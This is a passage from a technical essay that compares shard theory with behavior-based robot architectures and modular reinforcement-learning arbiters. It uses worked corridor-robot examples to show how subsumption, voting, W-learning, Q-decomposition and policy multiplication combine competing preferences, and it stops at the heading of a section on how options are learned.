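Gat, however, calls Herbert very unreliable in *On Three-Layer Architectures* and could find no record that it ever completed a can retrieval without a fault. According to Gat, no later subsumption robot matched Herbert's abilities, which suggested a ceiling on what the architecture could achieve. Gat contrasts Herbert with Tooth and Rocky III. Tooth found foam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb, and Rocky III did something similar outdoors. Both robots ran dozens of trials without failing. Their higher layers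 gave input or advice to the lower layers instead of overriding the lower layers' results.

Gat had worked on the rival designs and acknowledges that Herbert's task was harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. *New Approaches*, an article on robotics, noted that explicit experiments were rare in the field and that researchers mostly built demonstrations with no control condition.

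A 1991 critique by Hartley, which Gat quotes at length, gives a better reason to believe in the ceiling. Hartley had used subsumption and found that it wasn't modular enough. Higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Sometimes a lower layer should have overridden a higher one. Communication through the world often failed too, because very similar situations could call for different behavior depending on the context. For example, a robot's wheels might stop because a can is within reach or because a chair is in the way. Brooks accepted that scale was a problem, and his list of unsolved questions included how to make more than about a dozen behaviors work together. There were also no tools for predicting which conflicts a new combination of behaviors would cause.

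Only some of these difficulties would carry over to shards. Redesigning the controller was hard because people had to do it by hand, while training adjusts a whole network at once. But ambiguous situations are a problem for anything that responds to its current inputs, whether it was designed or trained. A shard that has to behave differently in two similar situations needs some input that distinguishes them.

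Several groups of roboticists arrived at the same remedy, an architecture with three components. A controller runs simple behaviors such as following a wall, a sequencer chooses which of them to run, and a deliberator does slow work such as planning. Gat explains the division by what each component stores. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores a record of the past, and the deliberator stores predictions about the future. The sequencer brought back the separate chooser that Brooks had removed, and it does much the same job as the high-level policy in an agent with options.

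### Spreading activation

Pattie Maes, who also worked at MIT, looked for a way to choose among behaviors without a central chooser or a fixed order of priority. *How to Do the Right Thing* (1989) proposes that the modules activate and inhibit each other until one is strong enough to act. *Adaptive Action Selection* (1991) restates the method with the example of a robot that has to sand a board.

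Each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, and lists of the conditions it is expected to make true or false. The module for picking up the board requires a board within reach and an empty hand. Its expected effect is that the board is in the hand, which is a condition for sanding it. Each module also has an activation level, which changes in several ways:

- What the robot currently perceives raises the level of modules whose conditions match.
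- The robot's goals raise the level of modules that would achieve them, in proportion to the strength of the goal. Goals it has already achieved lower the level of modules that would undo them.
- A module that can't run yet passes activation back to modules that could make its missing conditions true.
- A module that can run passes activation forward to modules it would help to make possible.
- Every module lowers the level of modules that would undo one of its conditions.

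Suppose the goal of a sanded board adds 20 units of activation to the sanding module. The robot isn't holding the board, so this module can't run, and it passes half of its activation, 10, to the pick-up module. The board is within reach, which adds another 10. The pick-up module is now at 20, and if the threshold is 15, it runs and its activation returns to zero. The robot is now holding the board, so the sanding module can run. The robot can carry out this two-step plan without any component storing it.

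In a real network, activation spreads repeatedly and decays at each step. A higher threshold makes the robot slower to act but lets activation spread further first, which is like looking further ahead. Other settings make the robot more responsive to its goals or to its surroundings, or more likely to continue what it was doing. Maes found these settings hard to choose by hand and built a second network of the same kind to adjust them.

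Like shards, Maes's modules are activated to varying degrees, depending on both the situation and the agent's aims, and they can work against one another. But activation only determines which module runs, and that module then has complete control. A designer also has to write down the goals and what each module does in terms shared by all the modules, whereas the parts of a trained neural network have no such labels.

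### Adding forces and counting votes

Another approach is to let several behaviors influence the same movement. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed motor schemas for this purpose in the late 1980s. A motor schema is a behavior that outputs an arrow. The arrow's direction is where the robot should go, and its length is how strongly the schema influences the movement. One schema's arrow might point toward a goal and another's away from a wall. The robot adds up the arrows and moves in the resulting direction. Allen had already added arrows within one of its modules, but Arkin's design uses this as the general method for combining behaviors.

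The drawback is that arrows can cancel. Allen's sonar sometimes led it to pick a destination on the far side of a wall. As Allen approached the wall, the pull of the destination and the push of the wall nearly balanced, and the robot stopped. A module in the third layer detected that Allen was idle and started a search for another destination. Arkin's robots could use a schema that added random movement, which helped them get out of such places.

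Adding arrows can also produce a direction that serves none of the behaviors. Suppose a robot has dirt ahead to its left, a charger ahead to its right and a pillar between them. The arrows toward the dirt and the charger add up to one that points almost straight at the pillar.

Julio Rosenblatt's voting scheme, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, avoids this by having each behavior rate every candidate direction from −1 to 1. An arbiter multiplies each behavior's votes by a weight, adds them up and picks the direction with the highest total. With equal weights, the votes might look like this:

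| Direction | Cleaning | Charging | Avoiding obstacles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Straight ahead | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The robot goes left. Without the pillar, straight ahead would win with 1.2, because it brings the robot nearer to both the dirt and the charger.

Rosenblatt's design is more like bidding among shards than any other engineered design so far. Every behavior votes on every decision, and strong support from one can outweigh weak opposition from another. The obstacle behavior votes against going straight ahead without favoring either alternative, which an option cannot do. However, Rosenblatt's behaviors vote on the robot's next movement, while an advanced shard is supposed to bid on whole plans. An engineer also chose a common scale for the votes, so that a 0.6 from one behavior could be compared with a 0.6 from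 another. In modular reinforcement learning, the ratings come from learned action values, which are not guaranteed to share a scale.

### Behavior trees

Game programmers developed behavior trees to control computer characters, and roboticists later adopted them. The leaves of the tree are actions and tests. Many times a second, a signal travels from the root down the branches, and each leaf it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". The nodes where the tree branches determine where the signal goes next. A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails or is still running. A fallback node runs them in order until one succeeds or is still running.

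As a behavior tree, the corridor robot needs only a fallback node with charging as its first branch and cleaning as its second. Charging returns "failure" when the battery is above 20 percent, so the signal moves on to cleaning. Below 20 percent, charging returns "running", and the signal doesn't reach cleaning. Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren proved in 2017 that any subsumption controller can be turned into a behavior tree by putting its behaviors under a fallback node in order of priority.

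The proof treats subsumption as a ranking in which the highest-ranked behavior that needs control takes it. This fits the corridor robot well. But Allen's third layer changed the input to a module in the layer below and left that module in control of the wheels. A single fallback node doesn't represent this.

Behavior trees are easier to extend than Brooks's wiring because every branch returns its result in the same form. An engineer can replace the charging action with a sequence that drives to the charger, docks and waits for the battery to fill, without changing the rest of the tree. But behavior trees are less like shards than voting is, because an engineer fixes the order of the branches and a branch that the signal doesn't reach has no influence.

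### Comparing the mechanisms

In *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, Toby Tyrrell (1993) compared several of these mechanisms on the same problem. Robots of the time could do little besides move around, so Tyrrell built a detailed simulation of an animal's life. The animal had to find food and water, keep its temperature within limits, stay clean, escape predators, avoid getting lost and reproduce. Tyrrell measured success by the animal's genetic fitness. The mechanisms, none of which learned, included several from the study of animal behavior, such as Konrad Lorenz's hydraulic model, as well as Maes's network and a design by Rosenblatt and David Payton.

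In one of Tyrrell's examples, the way an animal combines its needs determines where it goes. There is food with a value of 0.8 to the west, and food and water close together to the east, each with a value of 0.6. If the animal first chooses which need to satisfy and chooses hunger, it goes west for the better food. If it instead adds the values in each direction, it goes east, where the total is 1.2 rather than 0.8. Tyrrell concluded that a mechanism should not decide until it reaches the level of individual actions, because deciding earlier discards information about the other needs.

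Rosenblatt and Payton had made a similar objection to subsumption in 1989. When one layer suppresses another, the suppressed layer's preferences are lost, even if they would have helped decide between two equally good ways of doing what the higher layer requires. In their design, which researchers call a free-flow hierarchy, every need passes weighted preferences down through intermediate levels, and the robot chooses an action only at the bottom level. An extended version of this design did best in Tyrrell's tests.

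Maes's network did badly, and Tyrrell (1994), in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, traced its deficiencies to the way it computes activation. One likely problem is that its conditions are either true or false, so a predator on the horizon and one a few steps away would both make "predator visible" true. Tyrrell held that a mechanism has to represent stimuli by degree.

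These results favor something like shards, since the winning design let all the needs influence every choice. But Joanna Bryson argued in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* that, for complex agents, the ability to react to everything all the time may not justify the more complicated selection it requires. She worked in Tyrrell's simulated environment, using a mechanism with fixed sequences and a hierarchy. Once such an agent is following a strategy, it considers only that strategy's actions. With six strategies of five actions each, it compares six strategies and then five actions, instead of thirty actions at once. Bryson found further support in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, where modularity and hierarchical selection were among the features that tended to survive extensive use in real systems.

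Contextual activation would reduce the number of comparisons, because only active shards bid. If few shards are active at a time, an agent might get most of the benefit of a hierarchy without having one. If hundreds are active, Bryson's objection applies in full, although a neural network computes in parallel and may make thirty comparisons as quickly as eleven. A hierarchy also keeps an agent on one strategy long enough to finish it, which parallel computation doesn't help with.

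### Robots that learned

*Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (Maes and Brooks, 1990) describes an early project that added learning to a behavior-based robot. The robot, Genghis, had six legs and could already walk using the hand-built network from Brooks's *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (1989). Maes and Brooks gave it separate behaviors for swinging each leg and had it learn when to use them. Touch sensors on its belly gave negative feedback when it fell, and a trailing wheel gave positive feedback when it moved forward. Each behavior kept a record of whether the feedback was better when it was active, and under what conditions, such as whether another leg was raised. Genghis learned to walk as each behavior used this record to become more selective about when it was active.

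Taylor (1993), in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, found that the method did not transfer satisfactorily from a six-legged robot to a four-legged one. With some variations, the simulated robot fell only occasionally, but noise in the leg movements could make performance drastically worse.

At IBM, Mahadevan and Connell took the opposite approach with a robot called OBELIX, which had to find cardboard boxes and push them across a room. They fixed the conditions under which each behavior could run, along with the order of priority, and had the robot learn what to do. Its sensors gave 18 yes-or-no readings, which made about a quarter of a million possible states, and it had five actions. There were three modules, and each learned from its own reward by Q-learning:

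| Module | Priority | When it could run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting unstuck | Highest | When the robot had stalled | 1 for moving again, −3 for staying stuck |
| Pushing | Middle | When the robot was pushing a box | 1 for continuing to push, −3 for losing the box |
| Finding | Lowest | Always | 3 for moving forward to a nearby object, −1 for moving forward and finding nothing near |

Mahadevan and Connell also trained a single learner on the whole task, with a reward of 1 whenever it pushed a box and 0 otherwise. They tested the single learner and the modular robot with two methods for applying experience from one state to similar ones. In runs of 2,000 steps, the modular robot pushed a box for 72 steps with one method and 65 with the other, compared with 35 and 27 for the single learner.

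The modular robot thus did at least twice as well, but even its better result was under 4 percent of the run, partly because boxes are hard to detect with sonar. The comparison also gave the modules a large advantage, because the finding module got a reward for approaching an object, while the single learner got nothing until it happened to push a box. A single learner with rewards for each stage of the task might have done much better, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of modules from the benefit of more frequent rewards. Mahadevan and Connell's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture* describes frequent rewards as one of the main attractions of modules. Their longer report, *Automatic Programming of Behavior-Based Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 1992 and added data from a simulator. Konidaris later pointed out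 that learning directly over sensor readings, as this project did, scales poorly. Neural networks have since made single learners far more capable, so some later experiments had different results.

In OBELIX, Mahadevan and Connell let the pushing module stay available for five more steps after the robot lost contact with a box. If the module had run only during contact, a single slip would have switched it off before it had a chance to recover the box. They did the same for the module that gets the robot unstuck. A shard whose context was contact with a box would also switch off after a slip, unless something else, such as a memory of the box, kept it active.

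Genghis learned when to use its behaviors, and OBELIX learned what its behaviors should do. In both cases, people decided how many modules there would be and what each was for. According to shard theory, reinforcement produces all of this, including the boundaries between shards. Neither project tested whether learning can do so, because neither let the robot learn how to divide up the task.

### The basal ganglia

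The closest biological counterpart to bidding is in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain of every vertebrate. A reader compared Pope and Turner's essay with an account of the lamprey in which the basal ganglia choose among bids from different brain regions. Each of these regions specializes in one behavior, such as tracking prey, attaching to a rock or fleeing a predator. The region sends a bid to the striatum, the input area of the basal ganglia, and the bid's strength depends on information about the animal's surroundings and internal state. The basal ganglia inhibit all of the behaviors by default. They lift the inhibition from the behavior with the strongest bid, which then gains control of the muscles.

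Each region both makes a bid and carries out the behavior if it wins, which is a reasonable picture of a simple shard. Reward also affects the bids, because the chemical messenger dopamine changes the strength of connections into the striatum, and an animal can learn to bid more strongly for something that has brought reward before. Pope and Turner's essay leaves out the rule for settling bids, and for people, at least, the basal ganglia could supply part of it.

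If only the strongest bid counts, though, Tyrrell's animal goes west for the food worth 0.8, because neither attraction to the east is as strong. It goes east only if the bids for food and water are added together before they reach the selector. An artificial network also has no equivalent of the basal ganglia unless training happens to produce one.

Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave, at the University of Sheffield, studied the basal ganglia with robots in mind. They had examined Brooks's widely copied layers in *Layered control architectures* (1996). In 1999, with Kevin Gurney, they argued that a central selector needs much less wiring. If every behavior must be able to inhibit every other directly, *n* behaviors need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. With a central selector, each behavior needs one connection in and one out, or 2*n* in total. For 15 behaviors, as in Herbert's arm, the first design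 needs 210 connections and the second needs 30. Adding another behavior would take 30 more connections in the first design and two in the second. This may be one reason why Brooks's approach became so difficult beyond a dozen or so behaviors, and why evolution might have favored a central selector.

Prescott and colleagues later used a computer model of the basal ganglia to control a small wheeled robot with a gripper. They based its task on a hungry rat that carries food to a sheltered place. The robot had five behaviors: looking for a wall, following a wall, looking for a cylinder, picking the cylinder up and putting it down. The strength of each behavior's bid for control depended on the robot's sensors and on simulated levels of hunger and fear, with weights the researchers set by hand. The model selected behaviors in a sensible order without a stored sequence.

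Picking up a cylinder caused a problem like the one OBELIX had with boxes. The robot had to back away to make room for its gripper, and it could then lose the sensor reading that had prompted it to pick up the cylinder. The researchers solved this with a "busy" signal, which let a behavior briefly raise its own bid at a critical moment. The behavior still had to win the competition at every step, but its bid now reflected what the robot was already doing as well as what it could sense.

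## Adding up the preferences of several learners

Rosenblatt's behaviors voted on a scale that an engineer had chosen, and Prescott's group set the weights behind their robot's bids by hand. In modular reinforcement learning, each module instead learns action values from experience, using its own reward. These values measure how much better one action is than another, so they are natural candidates for bids.

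Dividing a task this way also makes each part smaller. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a simulated bunny that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 cells. A single learner that tracks the bunny, the food and the wolf has 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states to learn about. A food module can ignore the wolf and a wolf module can ignore the food, so each has only 25 × 25 = 625 states.

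The most common arbiter adds up the modules' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. This method can stop the corridor robot from ever moving.

### The robot that stays put

In the original corridor, the dirt is on the left, the charger is on the right and the discount factor is 0.6. If both modules use Q-learning, the cleaning module's value for Left is 10. Its value for Right is 0, because the episode ends at the charger. Stay earns no immediate reward, but Q-learning values an action as if the module's own best action will come next. For the cleaning module that is Left, so Stay is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The charging module's values are 10 for Right, 0 for Left and 6 for Stay.

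| | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning module | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Charging module | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The arbiter picks Stay, which leaves the robot in the same state with the same values, so the arbiter keeps picking Stay and the robot never gets any reward. Each module's 6 would be correct if that module controlled the next step, but the two modules can't both control it.

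With a discount factor of γ, the total for Stay is 20γ, which is more than 10 whenever γ is above 0.5. The robot can also get stuck when the two rewards are unequal. Suppose the arbiter multiplies the charging module's values by a weight *g*. The totals are then 10 for Left, 10*g* for Right and 6 + 6*g* for Stay. Stay beats Left if *g* is above 2/3 and beats Right if *g* is below 3/2, so the robot is stuck for any weight between the two.

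*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an attractor and compares it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between eating and drinking. A coin flip would save the donkey but not the robot, because Stay has a strictly higher total than the other actions.

An attractor can also occur when no action ends the episode. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has a wall to the south and three fruits, each two steps away in a different direction. A step toward one fruit takes the agent farther from the other two. Walking into the wall has a total value of 3γ², and a step toward any fruit has a total value of γ + 2γ³, so with a discount factor between 0.5 and 1 the agent walks into the wall forever. An agent can also get stuck wandering among a group of states that all have this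 problem.

Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, with one module for each place where a fruit might be. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. At 0.4, it played almost perfectly. But a low discount factor makes distant rewards hard to detect. At 0.4, a fruit five steps further away is worth only about 1 percent as much, and when the experimenters added a little random noise to the rewards, the modules could no longer detect distant fruit reliably.

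### Learning the value of what the agent really does

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed a better solution, called Q-decomposition, in 2003. The arbiter still adds up the values, but each module learns the value of the policy that the whole agent follows. The modules use a method called Sarsa, which differs from Q-learning in one term. It replaces max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action, with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

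This frees the corridor robot. Suppose both modules start with the old value of 6 for Stay, and the robot stays. The next action is also Stay, so each module's target is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. If the modules update all the way to this target, the total for Stay falls from 12 to 7.2, and the robot leaves. With smaller updates, the robot takes longer to leave.

The robot can't get stuck again. It can collect only one reward of 10 per episode, so the two modules' values for the corridor can't add up to more than 10, whatever policy it follows. Waiting one more step lowers that maximum to 6. For example, if the robot always goes left, Stay has a value of 6 for the cleaning module and 0 for the charging module. If it flips a coin, Stay has a value of 3 for each.

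Laroche and colleagues prove more generally that if every module observes the full state and learns the value of the agent's actual policy, the sum of the modules' values converges to the values a single learner would get from the sum of all the rewards. The agent then behaves optimally for that sum. This guarantee is lost when modules use the smaller state spaces that made them attractive. For example, the bunny's food module can't predict what the bunny will do next without observing where the wolf is. Even so, modules with only partial information learned to play Pac-Boy almost perfectly at a discount factor of 0.9.

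Another test used modules that value actions as if every later action will be random. This also removes the trap, since Stay in the corridor is worth 2.5 to each module, for a total of 5. But a random walk near a ghost often runs into it, so the agent becomes too cautious around danger, and Pac-Boy rarely ate all the fruit.

The proof also requires the modules to share a discount factor. Suppose a robot has to choose between a cleaning reward of 10 and a charging reward of 8. The cleaning module's discount factor is 0.5 and the charging module's is 0.9. At the moment of choice, the robot prefers cleaning, because 10 is more than 8. One step earlier, cleaning is worth 5 and charging 7.2, so the robot would plan to charge and then choose cleaning when the time came. Udell's drinker, who avoids bars and then binges, could be an agent of this kind.

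Whether shards could fall into the corridor trap depends on what their bids are based on. Policy-gradient training strengthens computations according to the return that followed the whole agent's behavior. If the robot always stays, it gets no return, and nothing strengthens the computations that favor staying. But shards that bid on plans could make the same mistake as the modules. A charging shard might favor waiting because the charger would still be there afterward, and a cleaning shard might favor waiting because the dirt would still be there. The agent would then put off both jobs indefinitely. To avoid this, the shards' world model would have to predict what the whole agent will do, including the effects of the other shards.

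Udell's *Shard Theory* suggests that each shard can represent one term in a utility function, and that an agent whose shards negotiated perfectly would behave much like a maximizer of the blended function. Q-decomposition with full information is an exact example. It also shows that such shards would be hard to detect, because the agent would behave just like one that had a single value function from the start.

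### The strongest module and the one with the most to lose

An arbiter can also give control to one module at a time. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compares several ways to do this. The simplest gives control to the module whose highest-valued action has the greatest value. In the corridor, each module's highest value is 10, so the robot goes left or right depending on how the arbiter breaks ties.

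The weakness of this rule is that it ignores how little value the winning module might lose if another module chose the action. Suppose one module values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. The first module wins and selects the first action. The second action would have been worth only 0.1 less to the first module and 0.9 more to the other.

Humphrys's own method, W-learning, gives control to the module with the most to lose. Each module suggests its best action along with a weight W, and the arbiter obeys the module with the highest weight. Every other module then compares the value it expected from its own suggestion, aᵢ, with what it got:

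loss = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′))

A module that is not in control moves its weight for the current state toward the loss it incurs because another module chose the action. The module in control does not update its weight. Its loss is zero on average, so updating would lower its weight until another module took over, and control would pass back and forth forever.

Suppose both weights start at 0 in the corridor and the cleaning module happens to be in control. The robot goes left, and the charging module, whose predicted reward was 10, gets nothing. Its weight becomes 10, so in the next episode the robot goes right. Now the cleaning module loses 10, but its weight never rises above the charging module's, so the robot charges from then on. If the charging module had been in control first, the robot would have ended up cleaning.

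W-learning avoids the trap because the arbiter chooses only among the actions that modules suggest, and neither module suggests staying. Humphrys also describes a purer version, which considers every action and picks the one whose worst loss for any module is smallest. In the corridor, the charging module loses 10 if the robot goes Left, the cleaning module loses 10 if it goes Right, and each loses only 4 if it stays, so the robot stays. This is even worse than adding up the values, because each module's loss from staying is 10(1 − γ), which is below 10 at any discount factor above 0. Humphrys didn't test this version but thought it was likely to be the best of all, while warning in the thesis that an agent that always compromises will never complete anything.

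Humphrys did not test adding up the values, but did test other rules on a simulated house robot with eight modules, for jobs such as collecting dirt and heading for smoke. Obeying the strongest module scored 15.3 points per 100 steps, and W-learning scored 13.4. In this version of W-learning, each module had access to only part of the state, so it had to use the same weight in different conflicts. Humphrys then tested a rule that settled each conflict before the robot moved, by looking up how much each module would lose if the robot took the current leader's preferred action. This took 2.3 rounds on average and scored 18.2. Each score comes from the best set of module rewards that Humphrys found for that rule, so the scores partly reflect the search for good rewards.

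The argument against adding is that many modules with little at stake can outvote one with a lot at stake. In one example from Humphrys's thesis, a module values two actions at 10 and 0, while six others value them at 3 and 5. The totals are 28 and 30, so adding selects the second action, and the first module loses 10 so that the others gain 2 each. If this was the first module's last chance to reach its goal, the agent may be worse off in the long run. Adding works better in another of Humphrys's examples, where one action is almost ideal for two modules and perfect for a third, and only a fourth module prefers another action. Humphrys expects that emergencies for different modules will rarely coincide, so the others will usually lose little when the agent obeys the module with the most to lose.

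Losses also help an agent finish what it starts. Suppose water is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent could drink right now, a one-step delay reduces the thirst module's discounted reward by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the water is one step further away, the same delay reduces it by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. A module's weight therefore rises as it gets closer to its goal, and other modules become less likely to interrupt it. If a shard's bid reflected what the agent would lose by pursuing another goal, the shard could keep control without a termination function.

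If shards bid like this, however, the strength of a bid would be a poor guide to a shard's importance. One of the house robot's modules was meant to investigate unidentified people. Another module, which looked for strangers, usually did this anyway, so the first had almost nothing to lose. Its weight was negative in seven of the eight cases that Humphrys lists, but it would have started to compete if the other module had disappeared. Similarly, a shard might seem inactive only because another shard was already bringing about what it favors.

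*Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020) describes a system in which each module bids for the right to perform its one action. The winner pays for this right, then receives any reward from the environment and the payment from the next step's winner. In the corridor, the Left and Right modules can each bid up to 10. The Stay module can only sell the same situation to one of them a step later, so it would lose by bidding more than 6. The payments ensure that only one module can count on each reward. Shards don't pay for influence, so only their training would keep their bids in proportion.

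### Arrow's theorem and the problem of scale

With Q-decomposition, the corridor robot goes right if the weight *g* is 1.1 and left if it is 0.9. An engineer who writes both reward functions can easily put them on the same scale, but this is much harder when the modules come from different people. Simpkins and Isbell tested mismatched scales by multiplying the rewards of the bunny's wolf module by 10. With an arbiter that added up the modules' values, this clearly lowered the score the bunny settled at, which depended on both finding food and avoiding the wolf.

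In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued that no arbiter can solve this problem in general. They treated the modules as voters and applied a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved about elections. Simpkins and Isbell list five conditions that an ideal arbiter should meet:

- Universality: it works with any set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers the same action, the arbiter picks it.
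- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether one action ranks above another doesn't depend on which other actions are available.
- Scale invariance: rescaling one module's values doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way every time.

If there are three or more actions, no arbiter can meet all five. The corridor robot has exactly three.

Scale invariance causes most of the trouble because it prevents the arbiter from comparing the strength of different modules' preferences. That leaves the arbiter with little except rankings, and majority preferences based on rankings can form a cycle. Suppose a cleaning module ranks three rooms as kitchen, hall, office, a charging module ranks them as hall, office, kitchen, and a patrol module ranks them as office, kitchen, hall. Two of the three modules rank the kitchen above the hall, two rank the hall above the office,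 and two rank the office above the kitchen. Whichever room the robot picks, a majority of the modules rank another room higher.

For the theorem to hold, rescaling has to include adding a constant to a module's values as well as multiplying them. This requirement is reasonable because, in a task that never ends, an extra reward of 1 at every step raises all of a module's values equally and doesn't change what it favors. If modules could differ only by multiplication, and all their values were positive, the arbiter could multiply the values together instead of adding them. Making one module's values ten times larger would then make every product ten times larger and leave the order the same. Multiplying values wouldn't help the corridor robot, though, which would stay because its products are 0, 0 and 36.

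Each practical arbiter gives up at least one of the conditions. Adding up values, following the strongest module and W-learning all give up scale invariance. A fixed priority like Brooks's makes the top layer a dictator whenever it has a preference. Simpkins and Isbell also accept a dictator, but theirs is a neutral arbiter that learns which module to follow in each state. It learns from a reward for the whole agent, but someone has to write that reward. It doesn't use the modules' values, so multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 made no difference to its performance. The arbiter does the same job as a high-level policy that chooses a new option at every step, and shard theory has no such component.

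The theorem mostly doesn't apply to an agent made of shards, because the shards developed together. In an artificial network, a single training signal adjusts all the shards through their effect on the same outputs. If the charging shard's bids were too strong, the robot would charge when it should clean, and training would weaken them. The bids therefore have a common unit, which is how much they change the agent's behavior. Scale invariance would be undesirable, since the strength of a bid carries information. Universality is unnecessary because the shards only have to work with the others that formed alongside them.

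But training can set the relative strength of two shards only if they sometimes compete. A robot trained in rooms with either dirt or a charger, but never both, would behave equally well in those rooms whether its charging bids were ten times stronger than its cleaning bids or ten times weaker. The first time it had to choose between dirt and a charger in the corridor, its choice would depend on whichever relative strength training happened to produce. The same problem would arise if someone copied a shard from one network into another.

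### Playing chords

Newer methods combine skills that an agent has already learned. One of them, generalized policy improvement, starts with several policies and a new reward. The agent works out how much of the new reward it would get by taking each action and then following each policy. It takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies:

action = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qⁱ(s, a)

Here Qⁱ is the value of taking action *a* and then following policy *i*. If these values are accurate, the agent does at least as well in every state as it would by following the best of the original policies.

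*The Option Keyboard* (2021), which André Barreto and colleagues first presented in 2019, uses this to combine options. It compares basic skills to piano keys and combinations of skills to chords. Each key is an option with its own reward, which the paper calls a cumulant. The agent learns how much of every cumulant it would collect by following each option. To combine skills, it gives each cumulant a weight and calculates how well every option would do on the weighted sum, without further learning. A high-level policy can choose the weights as it would choose among ordinary options.

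The corridor robot has two keys, a cleaning option that goes left and a charging option that goes right. Suppose both cumulants have a weight of 1, and Left and Right are each worth 10. If the robot stays and then follows the cleaning option, it gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 from cleaning and nothing from charging. Staying and then following the charging option also gives 6. Stay is therefore worth 6, so the robot leaves. The robot avoids the trap because it evaluates each possible future as a whole, so it never counts both going left and going right as the result of the same wait.

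A weight can also be negative. With a weight of −1 on charging, Right is worth −10, so the robot would avoid the charger even without any avoidance skill. This resembles a shard that bids against a plan. Barreto and colleagues argue that combining skills by their cumulants preserves the intentions behind them, which combining their actions can lose. They demonstrate the method on a resource management problem and on navigation with a simulated four-legged robot.

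People designed the basic options in these earlier experiments by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) replaces them with options that the agent discovers from its own record of which states tend to follow which. This removes one difference between options and shards, although the agent still has an explicit list of options and a formula for combining them.

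### Multiplying policies

Xue Bin Peng and colleagues took another approach in *MCP* (2019), which is short for multiplicative compositional policies. Their simulated characters have several basic policies, which they call primitives. A separate network, the gating function, gives each primitive a weight at every step, and the character multiplies the policies together:

π(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s)^w₁ × π₂(a|s)^w₂ × …

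The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each primitive gives a bell curve for every joint, and multiplying these curves gives another bell curve whose center is closest to that of the most confident primitive. Suppose one primitive would bend the knee by 10 degrees with a variance of 1, and another would bend it by 40 degrees with a variance of 9. With equal weights, the character bends it by 13 degrees. Since confidence can differ from joint to joint, one primitive can have most of the influence over the legs and another over the arms.

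The primitives learn by imitating recorded movements, and the character can reuse them in new tasks by learning new weights. *MCP* reports better results than earlier methods on the more complex tasks, but notes that the designers had to choose the recordings with some care. It combines primitives only within each time step and leaves combining them over time for later work.

Multiplying policies is closely related to adding values. Many agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), and multiplying two such policies gives probabilities proportional to exp(Q₁ + Q₂). If the corridor robot's modules chose actions this way, using their original Q-learning values, each would stay less than 2 percent of the time on its own. An arbiter that picked a module by coin flip would therefore almost always leave the corridor. But multiplying the policies makes the robot stay about 79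 percent of the time, because Stay is the only action that neither module gives a very low value.

An ordinary neural network could combine shards in a similar way. In many networks that choose among a fixed set of actions, the last layer adds up contributions to a score for each action, then turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula. If two shards contributed separately to these scores, the network would in effect multiply the policies that each would produce on its own, even if nobody had designed it to. A shard could then almost rule out an action by contributing a very low score for it. Shards could also interact earlier in the network, for example if one reduced another's activity before it affected the output. In that case, addition in the last layer would describe only part of the competition.

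In their 2025 survey, Klissarov and colleagues still treat combining options as an alternative to following a single option, and they list combining rewards among the remaining challenges. Engineers have not agreed on one rule for combining preferences, and "bid" would mean something different under each rule.

| Rule | What a shard's bid would be | Influence of a shard that is outweighed |
|---|---|---|
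| Adding values | The return it predicts from each action | Can tip the balance between the other shards' favorites |
| Obeying the strongest | The return it predicts from its favorite action | None |
| W-learning | How much it would lose if another shard won | None until its expected loss is the largest |
| Generalized policy improvement | A weight on one kind of outcome | Changes how the agent judges every available skill |
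| Multiplying policies | A probability for each action | Can veto an action |

Pope and Turner's description is compatible with every row. They don't say whether a bid measures a gain or a loss, or whether it accounts for what other shards will do next. They also don't say how a simple subshard's bid for an immediate action competes with a bid for an hour-long plan.

A researcher could narrow down how shards' bids combine by finding two competing shards in a trained network and gradually strengthening the weaker one. If bids add up or multiply, the probability of the weaker shard's preferred action should rise steadily from the start. If the strongest shard alone determines the action, the agent's behavior should stay the same until the weaker shard overtakes the other, then switch abruptly.

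## How options are learned, and why they collapse

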